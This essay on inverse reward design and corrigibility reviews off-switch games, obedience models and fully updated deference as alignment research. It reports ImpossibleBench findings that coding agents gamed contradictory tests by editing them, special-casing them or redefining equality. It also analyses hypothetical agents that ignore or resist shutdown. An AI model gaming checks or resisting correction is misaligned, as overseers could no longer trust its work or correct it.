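$$\rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]^2}.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the specified reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ describe how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state and take each action there, and $\chi^2$ measures how much these differ. The agent's score rises with the specified reward and falls as its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The reference policy scores 0 and serves as the baseline.

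Liu and colleagues prove that this score is a lower limit on the agent's true improvement over the reference policy, measured in the same rescaled units. The proof assumes that the intended reward is in the set and that the agent goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that also penalises unfamiliar behaviour. In a language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

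The traffic test bears directly on the objection about features. The specified reward counted vehicle speed, while the intended reward counted commuting time. The researchers tested two versions of the method, one that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features and a general one that does not. When they evaluated the agents on features missing from the specified reward, the general version did almost as well as before, while the weighted-sum version lost much of its advantage. Staying close to a reference policy that behaves acceptably can preserve things nobody wrote into the reward, because that policy already reflects them to some extent.

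The method still requires someone to supply the reference policy and choose the correlation $\rho$, and its guarantee fails if the intended reward is outside the set. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\rho$. They searched over several values and settled on ones from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the task. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.4 makes the penalty nearly five times as large relative to the specified reward. IRD needs more hand-made inputs, though, and the people or machines already doing the job can often provide a reference policy.

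### Whether agents act on what they know

The case for caution assumes that the agent acts on what it infers. In Lavaland it does, because the researchers wrote the planner to do so. This is less obvious for an agent whose behaviour comes from training, since it might infer what its designer wants and still pursue the score.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this with language models that write software. It used tasks from SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained problems. Each task comes with a written description and automatic tests. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the description, either by changing one expected answer ("one-off") or by adding a test that contradicts an existing one ("conflicting"). An agent could then pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate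 measures cheating. The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

In IRD's terms, the tests are like a specified reward and the description is like the intended one. The agents didn't have to infer which mattered more, because the strict instructions said so. These are the results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

| Tasks | Conditions | Cheating rate |
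|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Option to flag the task for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

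Some agents edited the tests even when explicitly told not to. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

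None of these agents ran IRD, and stronger models have since replaced them. Some cases may not have been deliberate. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that justified following a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and they couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. But the large effect of the instructions suggests that GPT-5 could often recognise the conflict and passed the tests anyway. A better posterior would not fix that failure, so builders of a trained agent also need evidence that its inferences control its behaviour.

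The option to flag a task is a fallback of the kind Hadfield-Menell described. The strict instructions already told the agents to stop, but this option gave them a phrase to submit that ended the task at once. It cut the cheating rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A fallback like this also needs a person to respond to the flag and an agent that will accept her answer.

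## Whether an uncertain agent defers to people

Cautious planning protects an agent only if it has a good default and at least one of its candidate rewards penalises the danger. Defenders of inverse reward design (IRD) also reply that people can catch the errors the inference leaves behind, because an agent that is unsure of its reward has a reason to let them correct it. An agent that takes its stated reward literally has no such reason, because it assumes the reward is correct.

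Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that he regards IRD and the main model of this argument, the off-switch game, as examples of assistance games. In such a game, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

### The off-switch game on the two-route map

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows $U$, but the robot doesn't.

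The two-route map works the same way if the long route stands in for switching off. Rob has trained on a map without lava, so he gives one third each to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. Compared with the long route, the short one is worth −7, +3 or +13. He has three options:

- Going round without asking is worth 0.
- Crossing without asking is worth $(-7+3+13)/3 = 3$ on average.
- If he asks, Alice vetoes the crossing when it is worth −7 and allows it otherwise, so asking is worth $(0+3+13)/3 \approx 5.33$.

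Rob therefore asks, and Alice keeps him out of the lava. This supports the defenders' reply, because an agent that had the same prior and planned for the average, but had nobody to ask, walked into the lava.

For a person who never errs, the advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

The first term is what Rob would forgo by always going round, and the second is what he would lose by always crossing. Here they are 5.33 and 2.33, so asking gains him 2.33, the smaller of the two. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever Rob thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is the same reasoning used for the value of information, where free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

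The result depends on Alice acting on what she wants and on Rob being uncertain. If Rob thought her vetoes were random, waiting would give him a weighted average of $U$ and 0, and he would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two himself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states both conditions and adds that the result degrades if the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

### How much error deference survives

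Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the stakes. If Rob assigns probability 1/3 to each lava weight, asking is now worth $(16(1-\varepsilon) - 7\varepsilon)/3$. That is more than 3 as long as she errs less than about 30% of the time. Under other beliefs, asking is worthwhile only if she errs much less often.

| Rob's beliefs about lava | Cross without asking | Ask an Alice who never errs | Error rate above which he stops asking |
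|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on −10, 0 and +10 | 3 | 5.33 | 30% |
| 1% on −10, 99% on 0 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% on −10, 99.9% on 0 | 2.990 | 2.997 | 0.2% |
| Certain of 0 | 3 | 3 | Any error at all |
| Half on 0, half on +10 | 8 | 8 | Any error at all |

The row with 0.1% on −10 roughly matches Rob's beliefs in the earlier example, where he wrongly assumed that Alice's software had a setting for lava. With the right choice set, he would have kept 50% on −10, and he would have kept asking her unless she erred more than 30% of the time. So his wrong model of the designer misleads him about lava and also makes him much quicker to dismiss her when she objects.

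In the last row Rob is quite unsure what lava is worth, but he sees no reason to ask Alice. Both of his candidates favour crossing, so no answer from her could change his mind. For an agent to defer, it has to be uncertain about whether its plan is good, not just about the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting is

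$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply this rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. Their example of a negative $\Delta$ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody should give the toddler an off switch.

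Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, as a precaution, strengthens its incentive to wait but also makes it less useful. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Orders that make no sense to the robot

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn what a person wants from her orders. In each round of the simulations, she orders one of ten actions, each described by ten features. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows the weights. She is exponentially more likely to order actions with higher reward. The robot can carry out her order or take a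 different action.

If the robot's models are right, some disobedience is good for the person giving it orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, and that it does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In the long run, it obeys an order only when that order is the best one.

The results change when the robot's model has the wrong features. If the model lacked some of the relevant features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. If the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the best possible result.

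An order makes sense to the robot only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. If the robot considers only one feature and can be ordered to take any of ten actions, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of that feature, so the other eight orders look like mistakes. With more features, there are more ways for an ordered action to be the best one.

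Rob has this problem when he registers lava as dirt. Her order to take the long route looks like a mistake under every candidate reward function, so he crosses the lava. The missing lava feature causes the danger and also removes his reason to follow her order.

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a wrong value for the rationality parameter. This made no difference to a robot that acts on the single best-fitting set of weights, because a wrong value only rescales those weights. A wrong value can change the behaviour of a robot that averages over its whole posterior, as an IRD agent does when it plans for the average.

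The robot that uses the best-fitting weights is useful in another way. It always follows the first order it receives if any weights could justify that order (apart from a technical limit on their size). Milli and colleagues turned this into a check for missing features:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders without question.
2. For each of these orders, it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to do what she asked.
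3. If they nearly always would, it starts using its own judgement.
4. If not, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying.

In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. A single written reward can't provide such a check because, unlike an order, it always fits at least one candidate perfectly.

Carey describes a robot that passes the check and still fails. Suppose an action has a good version and a bad version, but the robot's model treats them as one action. The person always orders the good version. The robot predicts every order correctly, so it concludes that its model is fine and performs the bad version forever. If the good version was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders. This is the same problem as treating lava as dirt, but with actions instead of terrain.

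Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

### A sign error that removes the incentive

The same mechanism explains Carey's example of a robot that, because of a sign error, takes a disastrous action even after it learns the true parameter $\theta$. The correct value of continuing is $2 - 52\theta$, but the robot computes $2 + 52\theta$. $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and shutting down is worth 0.

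| Formula | Value of continuing if $\theta = 0$ | Value of continuing if $\theta = 1$ | What a shutdown order tells the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −50 | $\theta$ is almost certainly 1, so it should stop |
| Faulty | +2 | +54 | The person has probably slipped |

The robot with the faulty formula has the correct prior over $\theta$. But under that formula, continuing scores higher than shutting down at both values of $\theta$, so the person's advice wouldn't change its decision. The proofs about deference don't cover this robot because they assume that its beliefs about the reward are correct.

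Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, so it never does anything useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expected to get by continuing, the result depends on trivial details. The robot leaves the off switch alone if avoiding it would lose a little reward, but avoids it and lets the disaster happen if doing so would gain a little, for instance by freeing the switch's parts for another use.

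He argues that an off switch is meant for when everything else has failed, so it must work even if the prior or the reward formula has serious errors. He therefore prefers the hard-coded shutdown module.

### Misleading answers

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent might not defer even if nobody has made a programming error. In his example, Rob is a personal assistant who could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But her answer could mislead him because he mishears her, she lies, or she is wrong about what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, he does better not to ask.

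Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring, since an agent can value information about people's preferences and still overrule them. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer as long as he can still decide for himself, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

Whether the agent is right to overrule her depends on its prior, so the original objection to IRD can also be made about deference. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the correct reward, but Neth thinks it is presumably "equally hard to specify the correct prior".

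"Equally hard" seems too strong, at least for lava. Suppose Rob considers only weights of −10 and 0, and Alice's answers are wrong 1% of the time. He asks her as long as his probability for −10 is between about 0.4% and 98%. Almost any prior written with a little care would fall in that range. But Rob acts on the posterior, which the wrong choice set pushed down to 0.1%.

Neth also argues that some agents have a reason to avoid information. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation for a realistic agent, and an agent that admits it might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can also rationally refuse it, since the information might be misleading.

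This matters for IRD because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined it with worst-case planning. If Rob plans for the worst case and thinks Alice might wrongly let him cross, the worst result of asking is −7 and the worst result of going round is 0, so he goes round without asking. He stays safe, but Alice never gets the chance to tell him that the strange terrain is harmless. Caution and deference are both reasonable defences of IRD, but an agent can't always get the full benefit of both.

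### When the agent knows things the person doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has written either legacy code or modern code, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

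| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it wrote. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code, which averages 1.75. So an assistant that shares her goals exactly will sometimes act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

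Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three system versions, she sees only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant always asks. If she can see the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to stop asking about one of the two kinds of code.

Deference is safe if the agent's observations add nothing to the person's, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. A robot with much better sensors than its owner therefore needs a good way to report what it sees.

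Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person can be a problem even though it raises her payoff in these examples, because the payoff may not include everything she cares about. An IRD agent with a missing feature is in this situation.

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the question to two agents that can each ask a person for supervision. They work out what an agent defending against the other must believe about the game and the person's rationality in order to ask.

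### When there is nothing left to learn

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this as an important limitation. If the robot could learn about the person's preferences another way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent thinks three goals are equally likely to be the one people want, and achieving the wrong one is worth nothing. It estimates that people would achieve half of what they want if they switched it off and carried on alone.

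| Option | Average value, by the agent's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pick a goal now | 0.33 |
| Let people switch it off | 0.5 |
| Stay on, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 1 |

An uncertain agent prefers shutdown to guessing if it can't learn any more, but if it can still learn, it prefers to stay on and may resist shutdown because it expects to know more later. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to study people, but it can do that in ways other than obeying them.

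People will be glad the agent stayed on if one of the three goals is right, but if none is, the same reasoning leads it to pursue something nobody wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it doesn't know the colour. The AI asks them what it is, and when they answer red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

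A comment in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that a distribution over reward functions matters only while the agent can still gain information. After that, an agent that plans for the average acts as if it were sure of the mean weights, however wide its posterior is.

### Whether a wrong prior becomes final

Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange on this problem between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replied that the paperclip story requires an agent whose prior gives zero probability to everything people really want. He argued that an agent with a broad prior would ask permission and act cautiously while it learned. Even if it settled on a slightly wrong reward, people who got 99.9% of the value they could have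 had would probably be far better off than without its help.

He also rejected the charge that learning only moves the problem up a level. If someone has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing an algorithm and proving it correct is much better than guessing the answer, although one could say that this also moves the problem up a level.

Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thinks any rule that people currently know how to state would give the agent a goal far from what they want. Having learned that goal wouldn't then make the agent any easier to switch off.

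Russell's analogy is a good answer to the claim that learning achieves nothing. It is weaker as a defence of IRD, because the analogy includes a proof that the algorithm is correct, and nobody has a comparable proof for a model of a designer. The evidence on how people write rewards also suggests that the 2017 model is wrong in several ways.

Defenders can also argue that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. Suppose the prior gives the true reward some probability, and the agent has learned all it can. If it still predicts that shutdown would be bad for people, it may be right, in which case they shouldn't want to shut it down. Otherwise it is mistaken, and more capable agents should make fewer such mistakes. If the prior ruled out the true reward, the problem is the prior, and everyone already agreed that IRD needs a reasonable one. In practice, the agent would probably never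 finish learning, so it would always have some reason to defer.

This argument is right that the failure comes from misspecification. But many people hoped that deference would protect them when the prior was wrong. If it works only when the prior is good enough, designers still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence. Giving the true reward some prior probability doesn't guarantee this, because a wrong model of the designer can lead the posterior away from the true reward, and some rewards fit equally well whatever the agent observes.

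Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains why such a procedure is hard to find. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent's task is to produce any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and he considers it far from solved.

A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets the agent imitate her. To do better than she does, the agent needs to know which parts of her behaviour are errors, and it can't learn this by predicting her more accurately. Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

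The problem of fully updated deference is weak evidence against making agents uncertain about their rewards. An agent that takes its reward function literally has no reason to defer even at the start, while an uncertain one may defer for a long time, which gives people time to find errors. The problem is much stronger evidence against relying on uncertainty as the last safeguard for a very capable agent, which might learn quickly and anticipate what it will conclude.

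### Which errors a veto can repair

Rob can recover from some errors even when he starts out overconfident. Suppose the wrong choice set has led him to assign 0.1% probability to a lava weight of −10 and the rest to 0, and he thinks Alice errs 1% of the time. When she objects to the short route, his probability for −10 rises to about 9%, and if the decision is still his, he crosses anyway. If she objects again before he reaches the lava, and he treats the second objection as independent evidence, the probability rises to about 90% and he goes round.

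Had −10 been missing from his list, a thousand objections would have left it at zero.

| Error | Can Alice's corrections repair it? |
|---|---|
| The prior on an unseen feature has the wrong average | Yes, if Rob thinks the feature could make his plan either good or bad |
| A wrong designer model makes him overconfident | Yes, if the truth still has some probability and she can object often enough |
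| The prior leaves out every reward that would make his plan bad | No, because he takes her objections for mistakes |
| He can't represent the feature she is worried about | No, unless a check like Milli and colleagues' makes him obey anyway |
| The reward formula has a sign error | Not if the error makes his plan look good whatever she tells him |

Deference works only for errors the agent already regards as possible. For other errors, its willingness to stop has to come from something other than its beliefs about the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, whereas the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to do what a person wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent a small set of separate utilities that guarantee it accepts correction in an adapted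 version of Garber and colleagues' game. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, this approach doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences.

An IRD agent could use a design like these to decide whether to stop, and use its inference to decide everything else. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as a working off switch. In "Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents", the switch works if the agent enters an off state after waiting for the person and receiving an "off" reply. This definition is also a hand-made input, but it fits on one line, and Alice can test it by pressing the button.
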